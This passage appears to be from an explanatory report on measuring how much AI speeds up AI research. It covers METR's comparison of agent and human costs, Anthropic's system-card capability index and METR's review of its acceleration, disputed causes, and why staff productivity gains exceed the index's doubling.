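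METR compared these gains with human work, which it estimated at 16 hours or about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human costs very uncertain, but the result suggests the best agents could compete with people on small improvements while falling behind on larger ones. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, though many weren't very original.

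### General indices in developers' assessments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. Even so, Anthropic uses a general index in its system cards, the capability and safety reports that accompany its models. It adapted the index from Epoch AI's and added many internal benchmarks. Few scores connect the internal results to the public ones, so values on the two indexes aren't comparable.

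The system cards use the index to measure how fast successive models improve. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the index should rise faster than before. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). The later card for Haiku 5.5 estimated about 1.7 times.

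Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic's invitation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku system card's because it includes unreleased models. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could argue that the index jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the same rate.

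A faster rise doesn't show what caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A return to normal progress after a slow period would look like an acceleration.

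Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

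This use of an index also doesn't show whether a model's general score predicts its research score. Anthropic's index could rise twice as fast because thousands of small tasks take less time, even if no model can do good research alone. METR found that staff mostly use the models as assistants. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports more direct tests of the individual model, on Kaggle competitions and real research bugs.

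Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model, a much larger effect than the doubling in the index's growth. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence, but both figures could be accurate. If a share *f* of the original work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). Speeding up 55% of the work by a factor of 12 therefore only roughly doubles the overall pace, because the other 45% is no faster. At Anthropic, the slower part includes people checking code, which became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.
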